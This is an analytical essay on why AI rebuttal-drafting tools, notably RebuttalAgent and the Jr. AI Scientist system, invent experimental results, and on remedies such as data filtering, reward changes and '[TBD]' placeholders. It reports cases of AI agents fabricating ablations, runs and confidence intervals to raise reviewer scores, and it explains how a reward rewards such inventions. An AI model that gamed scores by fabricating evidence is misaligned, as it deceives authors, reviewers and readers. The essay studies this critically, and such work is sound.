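Researchers who train models to summarize documents have faced the same problem for years, and some of them also drop whole examples. *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (2020) reports that removing headlines that did not follow from their articles from the training data made a model's headlines much more truthful, without clearly changing their word overlap with human-written ones. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022), Guo, Clavel and colleagues combined several automatic checkers to filter popular summarization datasets. Models trained on the filtered data improved on nearly every measure of quality.

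These results support removing bad examples, but the filters work differently from RebuttalAgent's. They drop a target when its source does not support it, whereas RebuttalAgent filters by what the reviewer requested. It therefore keeps replies that report results the reviewer did not request, and it drops honest replies such as "We do not have the computing power to run this," which would have been useful training examples.

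*PRISM* (2026) describes another kind of filter, NOVA, which removes examples whose content is unfamiliar to the model being trained. This makes sense for questions a model must answer from memory, but it is less suited to author responses, because an accurate description of a new method may be as unfamiliar to the model as invented results for that method.

Dropping whole examples is also impractical when most contain something unsupported. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), only 41% of the sentences in doctors' summaries of hospital stays passed both of the study's tests for support in the patient's notes. Almost every summary had some unsupported content, so *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) recommends revising the summaries and keeping them in the training data.

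The same could be done with author responses. Suppose a reviewer asks for a comparison with baseline X, and the authors reply, "Unlike X, our method needs no labels. We ran X on the same data, and our method wins by 1.2 points." The submitted paper supports only the first sentence.

| Treatment of the pair | Training target |
|---|---|
| None | Both sentences |
| Training exclusion | None, because the pair is gone |
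| Deletion | "Unlike X, our method needs no labels." |
| Labeling | Both sentences, with a tag in the input that marks the response as containing results missing from the paper |
| Declining | "Unlike X, our method needs no labels. The paper does not include a comparison with X." |
| Placeholder | "Unlike X, our method needs no labels. On the same data, X scores [TBD]." |

Researchers have tested versions of deletion, labeling and declining on other writing tasks, though not on author responses.

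### Deleting only what the paper does not support

The closest test is *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which started with 100 summaries that doctors had written for hospital patients. Many contained facts that were missing from the notes the model would be given. These facts were usually correct, because the doctor knew the patient, just as authors know about the experiment they ran last week. The researchers removed or replaced those facts by hand.

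They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. The number of unsupported or wrong facts per generated summary fell from 2.60 to 1.55. The model left out about as many key facts as before (3.73, compared with 3.77), so it had not become more accurate simply by saying less. The test covered only 20 patients, and the counts varied widely between summaries.

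They also gave GPT-4 five examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning it. GPT-4 averaged 0.70 such errors per summary with the original examples, 0.40 with cleaned ones, and 0.45 with none. It seems the original examples increased errors and the cleaned ones helped only a little.

Two medical students each spent 70 hours labeling 200 summaries by hand. At that pace, labeling 70,000 author responses would take decades. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested an automatic method. One model split each training text into separate claims, a second checked every claim against a Wikipedia article, and a third merged the supported claims back into prose. If no claims were left, the researchers replaced the text with a refusal. They compared this method with deleting claims at random, keeping the training texts equally long in both cases.

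Before fine-tuning, 29.6% of the claims in biographies by Mistral 7B, a small open model, were correct. The share rose to 53.4% with random deletion and to 69.5% with the Wikipedia check. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on which claims were deleted, and probably came in part from brevity, because the average biography shrank from 63 claims to about 12. Checking still added 16 percentage points over random deletion.

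A third version did even better, at 76.6%. It kept the claims that the model's internal activity suggested it would treat as true, regardless of whether Wikipedia supported them. This method is unlikely to help with author responses, because a model has no stored knowledge about an unpublished experiment. The check against a source can still be used, with the submitted paper in place of Wikipedia.

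Deletion can damage the remaining text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes a three-step procedure: cut the unsupported phrases, fix or remove the words that depended on them, and repair the grammar. In the example above, a later sentence such as "This gain also appears in our new Table 7" would also have to be removed. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), a model trained only on the supported fragments of sentences wrote truncated sentences with no subject. Another model, which learned from whole sentences but treated supported and unsupported words separately, wrote better, though only 55.9% of its sentences were factual. Current language models are much better at smoothing out edited text, so this is probably a smaller problem now.

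Developers can also leave the response intact and change the loss so that only the supported pieces count:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | earlier text, paper, comment)

where yₜ is the piece at position t, and mₜ is 1 if the paper supports that piece and 0 if it does not. The model reads "our method wins by 1.2 points" as context for whatever comes next, but training no longer makes it more likely to write that sentence.

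Rathi and Radford compared this technique, called loss masking, with two others: replacing the unwanted pieces with a blank marker, and removing whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, masking or replacing individual pieces damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than removing documents did. In their largest models, replacing medical words with the marker set back medical learning as much as a roughly 7,000-fold cut in computing power would, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. But they trained their models from scratch, while Qwen3-8B had already been trained on a great deal of scientific writing before He and colleagues fine-tuned it, so the benefit for a drafting tool could be much smaller.

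### Labeling the unsupported examples

A developer who wants to keep every example can label them instead. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, scored each training example by how much of its target text the source did not support. She split the examples into five equal groups by score and added a tag to each input showing its group. When generating text, the model always received the tag for the best-supported group.

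Her simpler score is

1 − (different words in the target that also occur in the source) / (different words in the target)

If a target has 40 different words and 36 of them also occur in the source, the score is 0.1. Her other score compares two models, one that is given the source and one that is not. It counts a word as unsupported if the first model predicts it wrongly and the second gives it a higher probability.

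Fillippova tested the method on short biographies written from tables of facts. Human raters judged 51% of the sentences faithful to the table without tags and 66% with tags based on the two-model score, with no loss in the number of facts covered. Tags based on word overlap raised the share to 76%, but the sentences covered somewhat fewer facts. When she trained a model only on the best-supported fifth of the data, it left out more facts. This is some evidence for labeling over exclusion, although her model was tiny by current standards and had no general training, so it depended much more on the number of examples.

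Word overlap with the paper would be a poor score for author responses. A sentence reporting an invented result may contain only one word that isn't in the paper, the number itself, and even that number may appear in another table. A useful label would require checking each reported result. Labeling also still trains the model to write unsupported results under a different tag, and its developers would be relying on that tag to suppress the behavior.

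### Teaching the model to decline or leave a blank

Deleting experimental requests from the training data teaches a model to skip them, but not how to answer a reviewer who makes one. To learn that, the model needs examples of good answers when no result exists. Trivia experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest this can work if the "I don't know" replies are paired with questions the model doesn't know the answer to.

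Training a model to decline the right questions is difficult. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain. It declined 63.7% of the questions it should have declined, and only 56.7% of its refusals were appropriate.

How well refusal training carries over to new cases also depends on the kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on the model's knowledge of the subject from false answers that don't. Researchers trained models on 1,000 examples of refusing in one of these two cases, along with 1,000 correct answers. A Llama model trained on the second kind refused 82% of new cases of that kind, but training on the first kind carried over poorly to new cases. An invented ablation probably resembles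 the first kind, because the model has the other results from the paper under review and can produce something that fits them.

A drafting tool has one advantage over these models in that it only needs to check whether the requested result is in the text it received, not assess its recall. Developers should therefore include examples in which the text contains the result and the response quotes it. Otherwise the model may learn to decline every question about experiments.

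Exclusion might even make this later training harder. Rathi and Radford tried to teach their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with medical words blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions noticeably more often. It is uncertain whether the same would happen in fine-tuning, where the model has already read about the subject.

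Unlike a refusal, a placeholder such as "[TBD]" shows the author where the number goes and makes no claim about whether the experiment has been run. A refusal such as "We have not run this experiment" may be false by the time the author reads the draft, because the experiment may have finished since. He and colleagues already used a large model to rewrite every response in their training set. The same model could have rewritten the pairs they excluded, replacing each new result with a placeholder. RebuttalAgent would then have had thousands of examples of how to answer requests for experiments.

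## What removing them fails to prevent

He and colleagues tried to keep requests for new experiments out of RebuttalAgent's training data, but the trained model can still write that a paper's authors have run some. The clearest example is in an appendix to the paper that introduced RebuttalAgent, where He and colleagues print one of its replies beside one from Qwen3-8B, the model they started from, to show how much training improved it.

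### The canonical-space reply

The reviewer was commenting on a method that builds a 3D model of a moving object from video. Such methods often store one reference version of the object, in what researchers call the canonical space, and work out how the object moves and bends in each frame. The reviewer could not find a definition of this space, and asked how the authors had chosen it and whether the choice affects performance.

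RebuttalAgent answered the last question with findings. It wrote "we have conducted additional experiments" and described tests that varied how the method samples points and which region it starts from. The tests supposedly showed that performance was robust to reasonable choices and that importance sampling, which concentrates the points where they matter most, led to slightly faster convergence and better coverage, particularly when the object deforms a lot. The reply gave no figures. It also described several revisions as finished and placed one in "Section X.Y."

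He and colleagues present this as a strength. In their commentary, they describe the reviewer's question as "fundamentally a call for empirical validation" and praise the reply for answering that call. They write about the experiments as though they had happened, and in stronger terms than the reply. They turn its slightly faster convergence into a significant speedup. They also say the full results are in an appendix of the revised manuscript, but the reply never mentions an appendix.

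They don't name the paper under review, but it is almost certainly *Neural Surface Reconstruction of Dynamic Scenes with Monocular RGB-D Camera* by Cai, Feng and colleagues (2022), which reconstructs moving objects from recordings from a single color and depth camera. Qwen3-8B's reply repeats a passage from that paper nearly word for word and cites the same equation, but the paper does not support RebuttalAgent's reply.

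| RebuttalAgent's reply | The published paper |
|---|---|
| The authors compared sampling strategies | Contains no such comparison |
| The authors varied the region that points come from | Contains no such comparison |
| The method picks points in the canonical space and maps them to the observed scene | The method picks points in the observed scene and maps them to the canonical space |
| The canonical space is fixed, and the method does not learn it | Trained networks map points into the canonical space |

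The experiments may still exist. Cai and colleagues' code page links to a discussion on OpenReview, where they could have reported extra tests to the reviewer without adding them to the paper. RebuttalAgent could not have drawn on that report, because it is never given the authors' own response. He and colleagues print neither the paper excerpt it received nor the rest of the review, but an excerpt cannot contain an experiment that the paper lacks, unless the submitted version had a comparison that Cai and colleagues later cut. The discussion might also have been in Qwen3-8B's general training data, though a model that had retained it would probably not have reversed a central step of the method or left a section number blank.

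In this case, RebuttalAgent therefore reported experiments that its input almost certainly did not contain. Someone may have run them, and a single example chosen by the developers can't show how often this happens. But the case is still strong evidence against the ethics statement's claim that the exclusion prevents the model "from fabricating evidence or data."

Qwen3-8B's reply to the same question is vaguer than RebuttalAgent's, but more accurate in one respect, because it describes the mapping in the right direction. The reviewer had asked whether the choice of canonical space affects performance. According to Qwen3-8B's reply, it does so significantly, while according to RebuttalAgent's, performance holds up across reasonable choices. Neither answer is based on a test in the paper.

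### How these claims get past the exclusion

The reviewer asked "does the choice affect the performance?" without requesting an experiment. Authors could answer with an argument or an existing result, or admit that they don't know. The exclusion rule covers comments that require new experiments, so a comment like this one would probably stay in the training data. Reviewers ask many such questions, such as how sensitive a method is to some setting or whether it would work with a smaller model, and a new measurement is often the most convincing answer. If developers dropped every question of this kind, they would also lose many that authors answer well by explaining something, which is the skill they want RebuttalAgent to learn.

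If these questions stay in the data, so do the replies to them. Some of the original authors will have run an ablation and reported the result, which the larger models could copy into the training targets. RebuttalAgent can learn from such pairs to answer questions about sensitivity by announcing additional experiments.

The larger models may also have invented evidence themselves. They were asked to write a convincing response, so if the authors' reply was weak or evasive, a larger model could have strengthened it with a finding that appeared in neither the reply nor the paper.

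Excluding examples also leaves Qwen3-8B's existing abilities in place, including the ability to phrase the outcome of an ablation, which it learned in general training. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Leaving examples out at this stage can avoid strengthening a habit, but it doesn't train the model to drop it.

The exclusion also doesn't change what authors ask for. An author who pastes in a review will include the request for a comparison with baseline X, and may want help with that comment most of all. RebuttalAgent then has to answer a kind of comment its developers tried to leave out of its fine-tuning data. The closest examples in that data are replies to other complaints about experiments, many of which presumably describe something the authors added or tested. The data contains few, if any, replies that show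 what to write when the result is missing.

The standard prompt does not fill this gap, because it calls for a persuasive and respectful response that strengthens the paper's case for acceptance but contains no instruction about missing results. The developers could also have run their filter on incoming comments and returned experimental requests to the author unanswered, but they describe no such step. Filtering comments would have caught "Compare your method with baseline X," but probably not the canonical-space question.

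### A reward that favors reported experiments

During reinforcement learning, each draft o that RebuttalAgent wrote received a reward:

R(o) = 0.1 R_format + 0.3 R_think + 0.3 R_resp + 0.3 R_div

A simple program computes R_format by checking whether the draft has an analysis, a strategy and a response. The fine-tuned model itself rates the analysis and strategy (R_think), the response (R_resp), and how natural and varied the response's style is (R_div).

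The scoring rubric for responses has four parts. Attitude and clarity cover tone and organization, persuasiveness covers the argument and its "evidence support," and constructiveness covers "the commitment to revisions and specific actions taken." An invented ablation can raise the last two scores, because its findings look like evidence and the claim to have run it looks like an action. In the main text, He and colleagues also list "the correct use of evidence" as a criterion, but the rubric they print contains no instruction for the judge to check whether the evidence appears in the paper.

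The prompt for R_think includes an instruction to penalize hallucinations, but the judge applies it to the analysis and strategy, which it compares with reference versions. A strategy such as "explain how the space is defined and discuss its effect on performance" could match the reference perfectly and still be followed by a response that contains an invented result.

R_div was meant to discourage formulaic replies. Its prompt instructs the judge to rate style, not technical correctness, and to mark down stock phrases such as "In the revised manuscript, we have taken the following actions." Penalizing such phrases may not discourage false reports of revisions, because the prompt's own example of good style, worth seven or eight points out of ten, begins "We have now corrected this number throughout the manuscript," which also reports a finished revision.

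The same appendix shows the effect of R_div by comparing two replies to a reviewer who asked whether an algorithm handles evidence variables, and whether users must restart it after introducing some. A version trained without R_div listed four changes that the authors had supposedly made. The final model instead promised a new subsection, which is an improvement. But the first reply states that users must restart the algorithm, and the second states that they need not. At least one of these confident answers is wrong, and R_div cannot detect the error.

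The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the drafts written for the same prompt. Here is an example with invented scores. Five drafts are equally good except that one adds a made-up ablation, which lifts its response score from 7 to 9. Its total reward is then higher by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The standard form of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each draft's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

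| Draft | Response score | Reward compared with the average | After dividing by the standard deviation (0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four honest drafts | 7 | −0.12 | −0.5 |
| Draft with the invented ablation | 9 | +0.48 | +2.0 |

Training makes drafts with positive values more likely and drafts with negative values less likely. The weight of 0.3 offers little protection, because if nothing else separates the drafts, cutting the weight to 0.03 would shrink the differences and the standard deviation equally, and the last column would stay the same.

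Reinforcement learning had a large effect on the finished model. On a 10-point quality scale, Qwen3-8B averaged 7.96 before any training, 8.27 with fine-tuning alone, 8.79 with reinforcement learning alone, and 9.42 with both. When He and colleagues removed R_resp, the average fell to 8.63, a larger drop than from removing either of the other two reward terms they tested. They do not report whether they also excluded experimental requests from the reinforcement learning prompts. Even if they did, the canonical-space question shows that a prompt that requests no experiment can still leave room for the model to invent one.

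### What a judge could detect

A judge, however capable, has little basis for telling a real result from an invented one without the authors' records. It might detect a reply that contradicts the paper, as RebuttalAgent's description of the mapping does, but it would accept a plausible invention that fits the paper.

A judge used to train a drafting model, though, does not need information about whether the experiment took place. RebuttalAgent had no source of new results, so any result missing from its input was a guess, even if the authors had run the experiment and found the same thing. A judge with the same input could check each reported result against it and deduct points for any that were missing. In the GRPO example, deducting more than 0.6 from the total reward would put the invented ablation behind the honest drafts.

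The reward's blind spot was avoidable, because He and colleagues gave the judge a relevant excerpt from the paper and could have asked it to check the response against that excerpt. How well the judge would have done this would need testing, since it was an 8-billion-parameter model grading its own drafts, and a model prone to inventing results may also be prone to accepting them.

### What the evaluation measured

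For the main evaluation, He and colleagues randomly drew 6,000 comments from the Re2 collection, none of which had appeared in training. They compared RebuttalAgent's replies with those of general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o3 from 2025, and those of RebuttalFT, a copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned directly on human authors' responses. A second model, Rebuttal-RM, scored the replies from 0 to 10. The researchers also tried GPT-5 as the judge and had people rate replies to 100 comments.

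| Model | Rebuttal-RM's average | GPT-5's average | Human raters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RebuttalAgent | 9.42 | 7.83 | 9.57 |
| o3 | 9.21 | 8.64 | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 7.96 | 6.02 | 8.50 |
| RebuttalFT | 6.35 | 4.22 | 6.75 |

RebuttalAgent beat its base model under all three kinds of judge, so the training made its replies more appealing. It also did well on a separate set of 2,000 comments, which mainly tested whether it could handle newer papers. Rebuttal-RM gave it an average score of 9.34 on that set. Its lead over o3 is less certain because GPT-5 ranked o3 well ahead.

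None of these scores measures fabrication. Rebuttal-RM is another fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, trained on more than 100,000 scored responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the model-written responses. For human-written responses, the team treated a later increase in the reviewer's score as a sign of quality and then scored those responses by hand. A response that persuaded a reviewer with a real new experiment would therefore have trained Rebuttal-RM to give higher scores to reports of new experiments, and an invented report is the same kind of text.

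Rebuttal-RM agrees with human ratings more closely than GPT-4.1 does, averaging 0.812 against 0.745 across several measures of agreement. This supports using it to predict what people will like, but its scores don't measure truth, because a convincing false reply can also fool people who don't have the authors' records.

The human evaluation has the same limit. Three people with research and reviewing experience rated each reply for attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness without knowing which model had written it, and their ratings agreed well. He and colleagues do not describe asking the raters to compare the replies with the papers, and people who did not write a paper can't know which experiments its authors have run since submitting it.

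The test comments were a random sample, with no mention of removing requests for experiments, so they probably included many. Rebuttal-RM scored RebuttalAgent's replies to comments about experimental rigor 8.91 for persuasiveness and 9.59 for constructiveness. When a reviewer complains that a baseline is missing, a model with only an excerpt of the paper can argue that the comparison is unnecessary, point to a result already in the excerpt, promise to run the comparison, or invent its results. Nobody reported how often RebuttalAgent did each of these, though reading a few hundred of the replies would have given a good estimate.

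GPT-5 gave the same category 6.31 for persuasiveness, much lower than Rebuttal-RM did, but 8.70 for constructiveness, which covers commitments and actions. o3's persuasiveness score in this category fell only from 8.99 to 8.13 when the judge changed from Rebuttal-RM to GPT-5. Replies that announce a lot of work but argue poorly would produce this pattern. A small model that makes only honest promises but reasons less well than o3 would produce it too, so the scores can't show which explanation is correct.

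The evaluation also doesn't compare training with and without the experimental requests. He and colleagues tested versions that left out the analysis of the reviewer, the strategy or several of the reward terms, and versions that used other starting models. Every fine-tuned version except RebuttalFT appears to have used data from which they had already removed the experimental requests.

RebuttalFT cannot replace the missing comparison. Training on unfiltered responses might explain its low average score of 6.35, but so might its other differences from RebuttalAgent: its training targets came from a different source, it does not write an analysis or strategy first, and it had no reinforcement learning. The scores also measure quality as rated by a judge, so RebuttalFT could have invented fewer results than RebuttalAgent and still scored lower.

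### Why filtering works better for facts

Data filtering has had clearer success when the aim was to keep a model from learning a subject. Rathi and Radford greatly slowed their models' learning of medicine by filtering medical text out of the training data. This can work because a model can state a drug's dose correctly only by luck if the dose never appeared in its training data.

A model can invent an experimental result without training on the removed text, because the result only has to look plausible and the prompt supplies most of what that takes. The reviewer names the baseline, and the excerpt from the paper may supply the dataset, the unit of measurement and the margin by which the method usually wins. Even a model with no medical training could presumably copy a dose from a leaflet pasted into its prompt. A user's request likewise gives RebuttalAgent much of the material that the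 exclusion kept out of its fine-tuning data.

The medical filter also covered all of the models' training data, not just their fine-tuning data, so its success is weak evidence of how well excluding data from training works here.

The fine-tuning studies described earlier, by Gekhman and colleagues and by Hegselmann and colleagues, are closer, and their results suggest that the choice of fine-tuning data can reduce hallucination. But both teams selected material by whether the model had the information needed to produce the target, not by what someone had asked for. Even after Hegselmann and colleagues cleaned the training targets by hand, their model's patient summaries averaged more than one unsupported or wrong fact each.

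### The case for exclusion

Even if excluding the replies to explicit requests doesn't prevent every fabrication, it can be worthwhile if it lowers the rate, and there is a good argument that it does. Without those replies, the model isn't repeatedly trained to answer "Compare with X" with a number it was never given. It instead responds as Qwen3-8B would have, which may mean hedging or promising the experiment.

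The measure is also easy to apply. A developer can carry out a simple version by reading the reviews, without the authors' code, logs or results. It doesn't interfere with any other safeguard. The developer loses training data for comments that a drafting tool can't answer properly on its own, because only the authors can supply the missing result.

A defender of exclusion could also point out that the canonical-space comment is not an explicit request. The case would then show that the rule was too narrow, or that reinforcement learning undid some of its benefit, and exclusion might still help with the comments it covers. This is a fair point because a single bad reply is compatible with a large reduction in invented results. The same model trained without exclusion might have invented them twice as often.

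Exclusion probably reduces fabrication in reply to explicit requests, compared with fine-tuning on everything, but nobody has measured by how much. There is little reason to expect a rate close to zero, because Qwen3-8B could already write such claims, the remaining targets may contain more of them, and the reward gives credit for evidence without checking it.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

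A direct test would fine-tune four copies of Qwen3-8B on equal numbers of examples. The first copy would train on a sample that includes requests for experiments and their usual replies. The second would train on a sample with those requests replaced by other reviewer comments. The third would train on the requests, but with replies rewritten to leave the missing results open. The fourth would train on a sample that keeps requests whose replies the input supports, but drops any example whose reply reports something missing from the input, whatever the reviewer asked. Testing the original model as well would show how often it invents results before fine-tuning.

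The researchers should test each fine-tuned copy before and after reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and rewards throughout. Otherwise they could not tell whether an invented result came from the examples or from the scoring. They should also repeat each training run a few times, because models trained on the same data can behave somewhat differently.

The test comments would come from papers that none of the copies had trained on. People with access to the submitted papers would sort them into types:

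| Type of comment | Example | What a good draft does |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request for a new experiment | "Compare your method with baseline X" | Leaves the result open or proposes the experiment |
| Question that invites an experiment | "Does the choice of canonical space affect the performance?" | Answers as far as the paper allows |
| Request for a result the paper already has | "What happens without the memory module?" | Finds the result and quotes it correctly |
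| Comment that needs no result | "The notation in Section 3 is confusing" | Clarifies, and does not claim that a revision is finished |

The third type is needed because a model that refused to discuss any experiment would have a fabrication rate near zero but would be useless to an author whose answer is in the appendix. For this type, each model should receive the passage that contains the result, so that a failed search for relevant paragraphs doesn't count as a failure of the training.

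Readers who don't know which model wrote a draft would then mark every result, experiment and completed revision that the model's input does not support, and count promises separately. They would not have to contact the authors or obtain any logs, because the models have no access to results outside their input. The main outcome would be the share of drafts with at least one unsupported claim, reported for each type of comment.

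The number of comments needed depends on how common the problem is. Researchers would need roughly 290 comments of a given type for each model to distinguish a 30% rate from a 20% rate, with the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 2,300 to distinguish 2% from 1%. The existing set of 6,000 test comments may well contain enough explicit requests for the first comparison.

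Testing this would take modest computing power. He and colleagues fine-tuned RebuttalAgent on two graphics processors and used three for reinforcement learning. They have also released their code and models, so anyone could measure the finished model's fabrication rate without training anything. Only comparing models trained with and without the exclusion would require new training runs.

The remedy would depend on the results. If removing the requests lowered the rate after fine-tuning but the benefit disappeared after reinforcement learning, developers would need to change the reward. If the rate fell for explicit requests but stayed high for questions like the one about canonical space, they would need to filter by what the reply contains. And if the copy trained on rewritten replies did much better than the copy trained without the requests, removing them would have thrown away the most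 useful examples in the data.

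## Instructions, placeholders and supplied results

Developers can also intervene during drafting by instructing the model not to invent results, giving it real ones to report, or having it leave a visible gap where a result is missing. These methods don't require retraining, so they work with any commercial model, and developers can combine them with training exclusion.

### A reviewer's complaint that led to invented ablations

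*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated research system built at the University of Tokyo. The system starts from a published paper and its code, looks for a way to improve the method, and runs experiments until the new version beats the old one. Then it writes a paper about the result. Claude Code, running a Claude model from 2025, did the programming and most of the writing.

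The system also reviews its own drafts. Language models fill in a NeurIPS-style review form, and the writing agent revises the paper in response. Its task is much like drafting an author response because it has to satisfy the reviewers with text after the experiments are over, though it edits the paper instead of writing them a letter.

When a reviewer complained that the ablation studies were insufficient, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. Miyai and colleagues had all the result files, so there is little doubt that this happened. But they say only that it happened "often", and do not report how many revisions they examined, how many contained invented ablations or how far the scores rose.

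The team generated six papers from each of three published ones and scored all 18 with DeepReviewer, a model trained to review papers. One of the papers they chose to release scored 6, although others built on the same original scored 6.25 and 6.50. When the team read those higher-scoring papers, they found more false numbers and claims. This comparison is very small, but it shows that a developer who generates several drafts and keeps the one with the best score may keep one of the least accurate.

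### An explicit ban and a supply of real results

The team tried two remedies. One was an instruction in the prompt for revising the paper: "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS." It applied when the feedback called for a new experiment, a comparison with data the agent did not have, or an impossible analysis.

The prompt also told the agent what to write instead. It should first try to present the gap as a strength or a deliberate choice. If that fails, it should acknowledge the suggestion and politely say it is outside the study's scope. This fallback is useful because a ban alone would leave the agent with no way to answer the comment. But the order is unfortunate because the first option can lead to false claims. If nobody considered running an ablation, calling its absence a deliberate choice is false, even if it isn't fabricated evidence.

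The other remedy was to supply more real results in an easy-to-use form. The agent received structured files describing each experiment, its settings and its outcome, including the ablations that the system had already run. Software also converted the ablation results into finished tables, where the agent could change the wording and rounding but not the values. Miyai and colleagues say the tables significantly reduced copying errors, but give no figure.

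They found the second remedy particularly important because, even with the ban in place, the agent tended to invent results unless it had enough correct information about the experiments. Again, they give no counts for the ban alone or for the two remedies together, so this is a developer's judgment, not a measured effect.

That judgment is plausible, because an agent that has a dozen real ablations on file can answer a request for ablations truthfully. An author can get the same benefit by giving a drafting tool the results of runs left out of the manuscript. But existing results can't include the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run, so when a reviewer requests one, the tool still depends on the ban and the fallback.

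The team also prompted one of the built-in reviewers not to suggest new experiments, comparisons or analyses, so the request never arises. An author can't give a human reviewer that instruction, although a conference can, as IJCAI did. In the same prompt, the team told the reviewer to make overstated claims more compelling instead of flagging them, which seems likely to encourage a different kind of inaccuracy.

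### Inventions that got past both remedies

Miyai and colleagues checked the three released papers against the code and results and published them with critical notes in the margins. In the notes, they identify several descriptions of experiments that did not match what the system had done.

| Claim in a generated paper | What had happened |
|---|---|
| The system also tried the method with a second scoring rule | It never ran this experiment |
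| Results are averages over three runs, with significance tests and confidence intervals | It ran the experiment once |
| Replacing a gradually changing setting with a fixed one hurts performance | It reversed the direction of the change and did not test a fixed setting |
| Two alternative formulas separate the data about equally well | There are no results for this comparison |
| Switching off a component called spatial correlation makes no difference | The component was never on |

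The invented confidence intervals are especially convincing. The paper's results table shows gains over the earlier method of 2.9, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.4 percentage points on four test datasets. The invented intervals for those gains are 2.7 to 3.1, 2.1 to 2.6, 1.6 to 2.0, and 1.2 to 1.6. Each is centered almost exactly on the gain in the table, so a reader who compared them would find nothing wrong. Real results can therefore also make a model's invented results more believable.

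An earlier version of this paper was submitted to Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written research, where AI reviewers criticized it for relying on single runs and omitting error bars. Nothing suggests the writing agent saw those reviews. A similar complaint from the agent's built-in reviewers would explain why the later version claims three runs, but Miyai and colleagues do not trace the claim's source.

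A researcher familiar with each original paper picked the best of six, so the three papers are not a random sample. The fabrications tended to appear in ablations and supporting analyses rather than the main results. Reviewers often request these analyses, and readers are less likely to check them.

The agent's model is now old, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably. The agents in *Into the Unknown* all worked under the same integrity rules, yet some made far more false claims than others, so the choice of model probably matters a lot. Nobody ran those agents without the rules, so how much the rules helped is unknown.

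### Turning the request into a task for the author

When a reviewer requests an experiment, Paper2Rebuttal is designed to give the author a task instead of writing a result. Ma and colleagues presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They also call it RebuttalAgent, but it is unrelated to the model of that name by He and colleagues. It needs no fine-tuning, because it divides the work among several prompts to an ordinary commercial model.

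Suppose a reviewer writes, "Section 3 is hard to follow, and the authors should compare with baseline X." The details of the paper and of X are invented. The system would handle this comment roughly as follows.

1. It splits the review into separate concerns, here the unclear section and the missing comparison. For each one it records the reviewer's exact words, the relevant part of the paper and a priority. Missing baselines get the highest priority. If another reviewer asks for baseline Y, that stays a separate concern because it needs a separate experiment.
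2. It searches a condensed version of the paper for relevant material and restores the full text of those passages. It finds a table comparing the method with two other baselines, but not with X.
3. It searches for outside literature, which its instructions require when a reviewer asks for a comparison. It finds the paper that introduced X and writes a short brief on what the authors can safely cite and how that work differs from theirs.
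4. It drafts a plan that separates what the authors can answer now from what needs new work. They can already explain how their method differs from X. The comparison itself becomes an action item, such as "Run X on the same data and report accuracy for both methods."
5. The author reviews the plan and can change it, perhaps by limiting the comparison to one dataset or dropping it because there isn't time.
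6. After the author approves the plan, the system drafts the response. If the comparison is still in the plan but has no result yet, the draft contains "[TBD]" where the number belongs.

The third step can supply real evidence without a new experiment. If the paper on X reports 82% accuracy on the same dataset, the authors can cite that figure. They still have to say whether the result came from the same training data and test conditions, since a score from a different setup may not address the reviewer's concern.

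Paper2Rebuttal keeps the request visible to the author, the one person who can act on it. The list of tasks also helps with planning, because an author with five days to respond needs to know on the first day which experiments to start.

If the author forgets to fill in a placeholder, the reviewer sees "[TBD]," which is embarrassing but doesn't mislead anyone. The author can find these markers before submission with a simple text search, but that search won't catch an invented result such as 84.3%.

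### A blank inside a false claim

The published prompt for the final letter is weaker than this design. In it, Ma and colleagues tell the model not to invent numerical results and to write "[TBD]" for any result it was not given. Their example of a correct sentence is "Our method achieves an accuracy of [TBD] on ImageNet, outperforming the baseline."

The number is missing, but the sentence still reports that someone ran the comparison and that the authors' method won. If nobody ran it, the sentence is fabricated evidence even without the number. If someone later runs the experiment and the method loses to the baseline, they could fill in the number and forget to correct the last three words.

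Developers can avoid this by making the placeholder cover the finding as well as the figure:

| Draft sentence | What it reports as real |
|---|---|
| "Our method reaches [TBD], outperforming X." | The experiment and its outcome |
| "We ran X on the same data, and it reaches [TBD]." | The experiment |
| "[TBD: run X on the same data, then report both accuracies and which is higher]" | Nothing |

The third version reads less like a finished letter, but the author can't submit it by mistake without the reviewer noticing.

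The next item in the same prompt seems to contradict the ban. It describes the letter's supplementary experimental data as "speculative (marked with an asterisk)" and says that, apart from the asterisk, the letter should read as though a person had written it. If the model follows the ban, there are no speculative data to mark. The passage may be left over from an earlier version that generated made-up figures, but the paper does not explain it. A model that followed the asterisk instruction could print a plausible number with an asterisk, which a tired author would overlook far more easily than a bracketed blank. The item after that allows tables of experimental results, where several such numbers could appear together. Ma and colleagues do not report how often their drafts contained placeholders, asterisks or unmarked inventions.

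They also print the prompt for revising a plan after author feedback, but not the one for writing the plan. This leaves it unclear how they instruct the model to separate existing evidence from new work, a step the whole design depends on.

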